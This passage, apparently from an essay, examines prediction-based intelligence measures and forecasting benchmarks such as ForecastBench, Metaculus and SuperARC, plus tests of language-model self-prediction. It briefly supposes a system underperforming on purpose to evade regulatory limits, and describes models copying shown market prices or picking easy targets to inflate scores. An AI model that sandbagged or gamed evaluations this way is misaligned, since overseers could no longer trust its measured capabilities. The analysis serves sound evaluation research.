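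Using statistics to find those variables can also remove the knower's points, leaving everyone with a score of 0, because the light is as regular as the counter. If the light is off at the start of every run, the sensor's mutual information with the environment is zero, like the counter's. Granger causality also gives the sensor no weight, as with the camera pointed at the lighthouse.

The examiner can make mutual information work by choosing at random whether the light is on or off at the start of each run. The sensor then shares 1 bit with the light and gets full weight, while the counter still gets none.

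A programmer could get round this with a private variable that copies the light's first state and then alternates by itself. This variable also shares 1 bit with the light at every step. The examiner has to unplug the light to discover that the variable keeps alternating without it.

### The order of the corrections

Gamez suggests subtracting the chance match inside the sum, before multiplying by the complexity of the predictions. The order matters because if the examiner weighted the scores first and then subtracted the even guess's 459 points, the knower would score −439, the coin-flipper 41 and the hedger −450. Perfect knowledge of the light would then earn only 11 points more than the hedger's complete ignorance.

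If the examiner weights by the complexity of the predictions, they have to remove private variables before compression. Suppose the knower stores a list of 1,000 random digits and also predicts each digit before reading it out. Weighting by connection to the environment correctly gives it no points for these predictions. But if the predictions remain in the file the examiner compresses, the compression ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.51, which raises the knower's score for the light from 10.8 to 276.

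Gamez also suggests taking a logarithm of the final total, because scores will become very large in complex environments. This wouldn't change the order of positive scores, so the coin-flipper's 500 would still beat the knower's 20. The logarithm also conflicts with subtraction, because only positive numbers have a real logarithm and subtraction gives the hedger a score of exactly 0.

Subtraction also makes it hard to treat the scores as a ratio scale. In the plain sum, the knower has twice the coin-flipper's score. If the examiner subtracts the even guess and weights both agents equally, the knower has 13 times the coin-flipper's score. If the examiner subtracts the random pick, the coin-flipper averages 0, so the ratio is undefined. Examiners could agree on one reference guesser, but a claim that one agent is twice as intelligent as another would then depend on that choice.

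### Counting only independent outputs

Another approach is to stop adding up matches. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts only outputs that are independent of one another, and divides the logarithm of their number by the length of the system's own description:

intelligence density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of the system's complete description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help us describe the other more briefly. A thousand identical predictions about a wall therefore count as one output. Choi uses the example of a river, which responds to almost any slope the same way, by flowing downhill.

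A table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits to store. Its density is log₂ 100, or 6.6, divided by 700, which is about 0.01, and larger tables have lower densities. A multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density grows without limit as the range of questions widens. Choi calls the first case memorizing and the second knowing.

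Gamez's 2021 formula does not capture this distinction, because it compresses an agent's predictions but not the agent. Suppose one agent has worked out that the light alternates and another has stored the 1,000 correct answers. They make the same predictions, so both score 20. They differ under Choi's definition, because the second agent needs more storage for every further prediction, while the first can continue indefinitely with the same short rule.

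Independence alone would favour the coin-flipper, since no toss helps to predict another. Choi therefore adds a condition called contextuality, which is higher when an output has a shorter description given the earlier outputs. After a long run of alternating digits, the correct continuation takes almost no bits to describe, while a thousand coin tosses take about a thousand. Being hard to compress therefore lowers the coin-flipper's contextuality, although it raises its score under the 2021 formula.

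Counters remain a problem. Neighbouring values of a counter aren't independent, because adding 1 turns one into the next, but knowing the value 4,817 hardly helps anyone describe 902,356. A short program with unlimited memory can count forever, so it seems to satisfy Choi's condition for knowing if we treat the number of steps as its input. The definition applies only within a chosen domain, such as arithmetic or chess, so an examiner could exclude the counter by choosing a domain outside the agent.

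Density also favours small systems. A single logic gate, which Choi describes with about 4 bits, has a density of 0.25, roughly 25 times that of the multiplication table. Choi's main criterion is how density grows as the domain expands, rather than its value at any one size. This criterion separates a rule from a stored list, but it doesn't give an examiner a sensible way to rank two finite agents.

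### What the 2025 experiments leave open

Gamez tested whether the algorithm for the 2025 measure was practical by applying it to an agent in a virtual maze and an agent that predicts time series. It produced a measurement for both. Testing whether the measurements reflect understanding would require agents designed to score well without understanding much, such as the coin-flipper and the counter-keeper.

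Ordinary learning agents may not reveal these faults. For example, the agent in the 2021 maze begins as a hedger. As it learns, its matches improve and its predictions become more varied, which tends to make them harder to compress, so both parts of the formula can rise together. But an agent that began with random guesses could lose points as it learned, as in the example of the light.

The time-series test would be an easy way to check this. An experimenter could run a random guesser on the same data, reverse some of a good forecaster's predictions, and add a few private counters. If any of these scored higher than the original forecaster, the experimenter could conclude that the measure had failed without needing a theory of intelligence.

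Gamez also uses IQ tests to support the measure, in an argument that Chen quotes. Many of these tests ask people to continue a series of numbers or shapes. In Raven's matrices, for example, they see two sequences of shapes and have to complete a third. Performance on these puzzles is closely linked to general intelligence, so Gamez expects people who predict better to get higher IQ scores.

The success of Raven's matrices supports a link between prediction and intelligence, but only when someone else chooses the questions. A candidate gets no marks for predicting a private counter, and a wrong answer doesn't earn extra marks for being hard to compress. The test's success is therefore weak evidence for a measure that adds up an agent's predictions about its own internal states.

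Chen also discusses Gamez's claim that, for an AI system, predicting accurately is equivalent to achieving its goals. Chen accepts this for a system designed to do one thing, but doubts that it holds for a system that has many goals or creates its own. A similar distinction applies to trivial predictions, because the designer of a single-purpose forecaster chooses what it predicts, while a more independent agent may be able to choose easy targets.

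In the 2021 paper, Gamez suggests that an observer of a small system could try different ways of choosing its internal states to find the one that gives the highest intelligence. With an uncorrected formula, this search would favour choices that inflate the score. In a computer's memory, it might pick the system clock and a stored list of random numbers, then divide both into single digits. Gamez proposes combining the search with an analysis of how the states are connected to the environment. That analysis would have to come first, to keep private variables out of the search.

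Some developers might also want their systems to score badly. Gamez thinks that scores could one day help identify dangerous AI systems, and that laws could limit how intelligent a system may be in particular environments. A program with an exact model of the light's behavior could report 50/50 every time and get the same score as the hedger. A proper scoring rule would not reveal this, because it rewards honest predictions only if the agent is trying to score well.

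## Do trivial predictions inflate scores in current tests of AI systems?

In most current tests of AI systems, the examiner chooses the questions, so a system can't raise its score by predicting its own counters. But easy questions, blind guesses and copied answers can still raise it. The problem is clearest in forecasting tests, which ask language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) for the probabilities of future events. Different models often answer different questions, and some questions are much easier than others.

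### Correcting for easy questions

A forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that this holds even for a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. If the forecaster's average is 0.09, they should skip any question with a probability between 10% and 90%, because even an honest forecast on it has an expected score worse than 0.09.

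Giving everyone the same questions removes this temptation, but the average can still be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% for every coin toss, and averages 0.125, where lower is better. Another knows only how common the rare events are, but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses instead of 0.25. The second forecaster looks better, with an average of about 0.10, because the rare events add so little to either forecaster's score.

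ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are generated from databases, for example about whether a measure of expected inflation will rise. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that ForecastBench began with plain Brier scores, which worked only while all the forecasters had the same questions. A model released this year can't forecast events that were settled last year, so the benchmark now adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

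adjusted score = B − γ + γ̄

B is the forecaster's Brier score on a question, γ is the question's estimated difficulty, and γ̄ is the average difficulty of a reference set. Adding γ̄ only shifts every score by the same amount. For a market question, γ is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For a database question, a statistical model estimates γ by separating the effect of the question from the effect of the forecaster.

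Predicting that a wall will stay up adds almost nothing to a forecaster's score under this scheme, because the market's probability would also be close to 100%. Giving a 50% chance of heads on a coin toss adds nothing either. On a shared list of questions, however, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so the forecaster who got every rare event right would still come second.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score into a Brier Index:

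index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score))

If the average is negative, the formula uses 0 instead. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes 100% as perfect and 50% as an uninformed guess. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, someone who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and a 49% chance to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of 51%.

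On a single question the index falls in proportion to the error, so, like the linear score, it rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. When a reader pointed out that the index might not be proper, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed but said the ranking is unaffected. That is right as long as the square root is taken after averaging, because it then doesn't change the order of the averages.

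### Copying the market price

A model can do well on ForecastBench without forecasting anything, because many models see a market price in the question and can copy it. GPT-4.5 was the best AI system on the leaderboard in late 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, and exactly matched them on 26 of 122 questions. They concluded that this tactic works but is weak evidence of the model's abilities.

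GPT-4.5's adjusted Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Bastani and colleagues also calculated that GPT-4.5 achieved 60% of the possible improvement over always predicting 50%, while the superforecasters achieved 68%. But always predicting 50% is a weak baseline for questions that already have a market price.

AI systems have since caught up, at least on this benchmark. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

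The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is "extrapolated, not head-to-head", because people and machines answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists this weakness among its caveats and plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

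In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that a forecaster who repeated the price shown in the question would have scored an index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the price, but about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying it. ForecastBench's own basic models had a median of 51.5 when they didn't see the price and 68.1 when they did, which was still lower than the score for copying it exactly.

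Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The test was harder than this suggests, because it compared entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question. Nobody has independently checked the analysis, although its code and data are public.

The adjustment has two smaller faults, according to the same analysis. First, average forecasters trail the market by less on questions that are hard for the market, so a difficult set slightly favors them. For the superforecasters the effect was negligible. Second, the index changes when the pool of questions changes. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because γ̄ rose by 37%. Their forecasts were two years old, and their score relative to the market hadn't changed. Indexes from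 different months therefore can't be compared.

ForecastBench discourages forecasters from skipping hard questions by requiring 95% coverage and recording a missing forecast as 50%. These rules and the difficulty adjustment remove most of the gain from choosing easy questions. The published scores still don't separate copying from forecasting.

### Scoring against other forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses two scores based on logarithms. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Baseline score for a yes-or-no question as

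Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The Peer score compares the forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

Peer = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ)

Here the pᵢ are the other forecasters' probabilities for what happened. The Peer scores on a question add up to 0, so a forecaster can gain only by doing better than the others.

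Suppose an agent answers an easy question and a hard one, and both events happen. The table compares the scores, assuming the market and all the other forecasters gave the same probability.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's probability | 99% | 60% |
| Everyone else's probability | 99% | 30% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Brier score minus the market's | 0 | −0.33 |
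| Baseline score | +99 | +26 |
| Peer score | 0 | +69 |

The plain Brier score and the Baseline score give the agent a better result on the easy question. The Peer score and ForecastBench's adjustment give credit only for the hard question, where the agent knew something that others didn't.

Metaculus ranks forecasters in its tournaments by the sum of their Peer scores. Like Gamez's sum, this rewards those who answer more questions, but here an ordinary answer adds nothing on average. Metaculus says it uses the sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, one bot answered only 51 of 297 questions and came 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five.

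The tournaments also partly correct for splitting one fact into many predictions. Metaculus can give less weight to questions that are closely correlated with others in the same tournament. It also hides the crowd's forecast at first on many questions to stop people from copying it, since that forecast usually beats most individuals.

In the spring comparison, a team of leading bots scored 1.25 points less per question than a team of ten professional forecasters across 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots had been 20 points behind in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

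Peer scores give no credit for what every forecaster knows, but their baseline depends on who takes part. The same forecasts would earn more points against weak opponents, so a Peer score from a tournament full of simple bots doesn't measure the same thing as one earned against professionals.

### Setting a guess to zero

Rescaling a score so that guessing earns nothing is still common where questions have different numbers of options. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests forecasting systems on multiple-choice questions among others, divides differences in Brier score by 1 − 1/K, the score of an even guess among K options. (This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options.)

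With four options, an even guess scores 0.75. A model that gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of the others scores 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.16, so the model's error is 84% lower than that of an even guess. With two options, an even guess scores 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives it a score of 1, as before. Metaculus's Baseline score for multiple-choice questions similarly divides the gain over an even guess by ln N, where N is the number of options. The model above would get a Baseline score of 74 out of 100.

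This removes the advantage of guessing on questions with few options. Like the exam correction for guessing, it doesn't discount easy questions.

It also does not remove guesses based on frequencies. Suppose 5% of a test's yes-or-no questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 5% every time, without reading the questions, has a Brier error 81% lower than someone who always says 50%, and an average Baseline score of about 71. As of November 2023, the average Baseline score of real forecasters on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions was 13. An examiner can balance the answers in an ordinary multiple-choice exam but cannot control how future events turn out.

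*Evolving with Open Worlds* subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems on each question. It also sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard, according to how uncertain the systems' combined forecast is, and reports each group separately, so that many easy questions can't hide failures on hard ones. But a question on which all the systems are confidently wrong would count as easy.

### Rating what each question demands

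All these adjustments measure a question's difficulty by how well others answer it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a paper by Hernández-Orallo and co-authors, instead rates what a question requires. Its demand levels are meant not to depend on the population tested, so adding weaker or stronger systems to the comparison shouldn't change them.

The method has 18 rubrics, which cover abilities such as spatial reasoning and verbal comprehension, and areas of knowledge such as natural science. In *Scales++* (2025), which uses the method to choose small sets of test questions, a language model, GPT-4o, gives each question a level from 0 to 5 on every rubric. A question about the boiling point of a solution might get a high level for scientific knowledge and 0 for understanding other minds.

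A system's ability is then a position on the same scale, roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a test has 100 questions at each level from 1 to 5, and a system gets 100%, 95%, 70%, 30% and 5% of them right. Its accuracy is 60%, and its success rate falls to 50% at about level 3.5, so its ability is about 3.5. If the examiner adds 10,000 questions at level 1 and the system gets them all right, its accuracy rises to 98%, but its ability stays the same. The wall agent therefore can't raise its ability by answering more level-1 questions.

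Guessing can still shift the level at which a system reaches 50%. If the questions have four options and the system guesses whenever it doesn't know, it reaches 50% where it knows only a third of the answers. If the figures above are treated as the share of answers it knows, that happens at about level 3.9. The paper records an "unguessability" level for each question and uses it, along with the demands, to predict whether a system will get a new question right. An ability estimate would need a similar correction for guessing.

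The scales also depend on how accurately GPT-4o rates the questions. If it overrates an easy question, a system gets credit for an ability it didn't need. A demand level describes what a question requires of somebody who works out the answer, but a system that saw the answer during training can pass a level-5 question by remembering it. The scales are therefore better at preventing credit for easy questions than for memorised ones.

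### Reprinting a sequence or finding its rule

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues try to distinguish memory from understanding by asking for an explanation of the data. They gave language models short sequences of digits and asked for formulas or programs that reproduce them. They also asked models specialised in time series to predict the next digit.

The main score comes from 100 binary sequences. Suppose one of them is 010101010101. A model can reprint it, list the positions of the 1s (2, 4, 6 and so on), or give a rule such as "alternate, starting with 0". All three reproduce the sequence exactly, but only the rule can continue it. The score is

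φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are correct rules, lists of positions and reprints. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the formulas are simple compared with the sequences they produce. A model that reprints everything can't score more than 0.01, and a model that found the shortest rule every time would score close to 1.

| Model | Rules | Positions | Reprints | Wrong | Score |
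|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

A score based only on correct answers would rate ChatGPT-4o mini as perfect and Claude 3.5 as a failure. SuperARC ranks Claude higher because Claude found a few rules. This ranking method is close to Choi's distinction between memorizing and knowing, and it avoids the fault in Gamez's 2021 formula, which gives more credit to predictions that are harder to compress.

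The ranking depends heavily on the weights, which the researchers chose. ChatGPT-4.5 leads the language models although it found no rules. If a list of positions were worth a hundredth instead of a tenth, ChatGPT-4.5's score would fall to 0.004, below the 0.008 for reprinting everything, and Claude 3.5 would lead with about 0.028. By the test's own measure, the few rules that Claude found were more complex than the data. Their δ was 0.45, while a reprint gets up to 0.76 because it is exactly as complex as the sequence.

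Reprinting the sequence is also sometimes the right answer, because most random sequences can't be compressed. A model that correctly classifies a sequence as incompressible and reprints it has missed no pattern, but SuperARC would still give it at most a hundredth of the credit.

The zeros for the newer models are hard to interpret. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take them as a sign that models can get worse at basic reasoning while improving on other benchmarks. But a model that can write programs can surely copy a short string of digits. The newer models may have tried to give rules and failed, while the older ones just copied the digits. If so, part of the difference comes from how the models interpreted the task. The table has no results for models released later in 2026.

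The researchers' own method ranks first, with a perfect score of 1.000. It looks up small pieces of a sequence in a table of short programs that generate them, and combines the results. It also supplies the complexity estimates behind δ, and the researchers say that it excels "by design", so its score isn't independent evidence of intelligence. They acknowledge that its estimates depend on how it divides a sequence into pieces and can miss patterns that run across them, but argue that this matters little for short sequences.

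They also left integer sequences out of the main ranking because the language models did much better on them, probably by recalling familiar series such as the Fibonacci numbers. This makes memorised answers less likely but also removes the part of the test where the models found the most rules. The paper concludes that further progress will require combining language models with symbolic methods like the researchers' own. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, the senior author, Hector Zenil, founded a company that applies "Superintelligence" to healthcare. The findings would be more convincing if a group with no stake in the method replicated them.

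Lucky guesses, an older problem, also inflated scores on the next-digit test. Random guessing would be right half the time on binary sequences. On those with a pattern, Lag-Llama, the best of the time-series models, was right 70% of the time, so it made only 40% fewer errors than random guessing would. Two other models barely reached 50%, almost no better than guessing.

### Can language models predict themselves?

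In tests of self-prediction, researchers ask a language model what it would do in an imagined situation and then check what it does. A model that behaves the same way most of the time can pass without any self-knowledge. If 40% of a model's answers begin with the letter T, it can be right 40% of the time by always predicting T. Raising its accuracy to 46% would remove only a tenth of the remaining errors.

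*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, used this baseline of always naming the most common behaviour. Without special training, only GPT-4o beat it, and only slightly. GPT-4o and Llama 70B both predicted their own behaviour better than they matched other models' behaviour, but Llama still didn't beat the baseline. An examiner who reported only accuracy would have credited these models with self-knowledge for scores that a simple frequency count could match.

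Binder and colleagues then trained models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models to predict that same behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did. This comparison is stricter in one respect, because the other models can also learn which answers are common. But training can also change a model's behaviour, and a model whose answers have become more uniform is easier to predict. Researchers should therefore measure again after training how often the model gives its most common answer.

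*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests by Laine and colleagues in which models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs fairly well. But when the models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, all of them did only marginally better than chance. This test is useful because general knowledge of the task doesn't favour either answer.

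The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with grammar. Researchers compared models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to the survey, the evidence is mixed for privileged access, meaning knowledge of oneself that an outsider with the same behavioural data would lack.

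*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. Since a strange sentence suggests a high temperature, any reader could guess reasonably well. The researchers therefore also show the sentence to another model, telling it only that a language model wrote it. If the other model judges the temperature equally well, the first model's correct answer is no evidence of introspection.

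*Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies the outsider comparison to a model's knowledge of whether its answers are correct. It trains a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activity, then compares it with the best classifier trained on another model's activity. Without this comparison, a classifier could appear to show self-knowledge just by recognising easy questions, which almost any model gets right. *Masked by Consensus* also notes evidence that models' advantage in predicting themselves is often limited to simple settings and doesn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar tasks.

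The most-common-behaviour baseline blocks credit for rigid habits, and the outsider comparison for anything visible from outside. Neither shows how a model gets the remaining predictions right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. A model can use those concepts both to answer a question and to predict its answer, without observing its own thinking.
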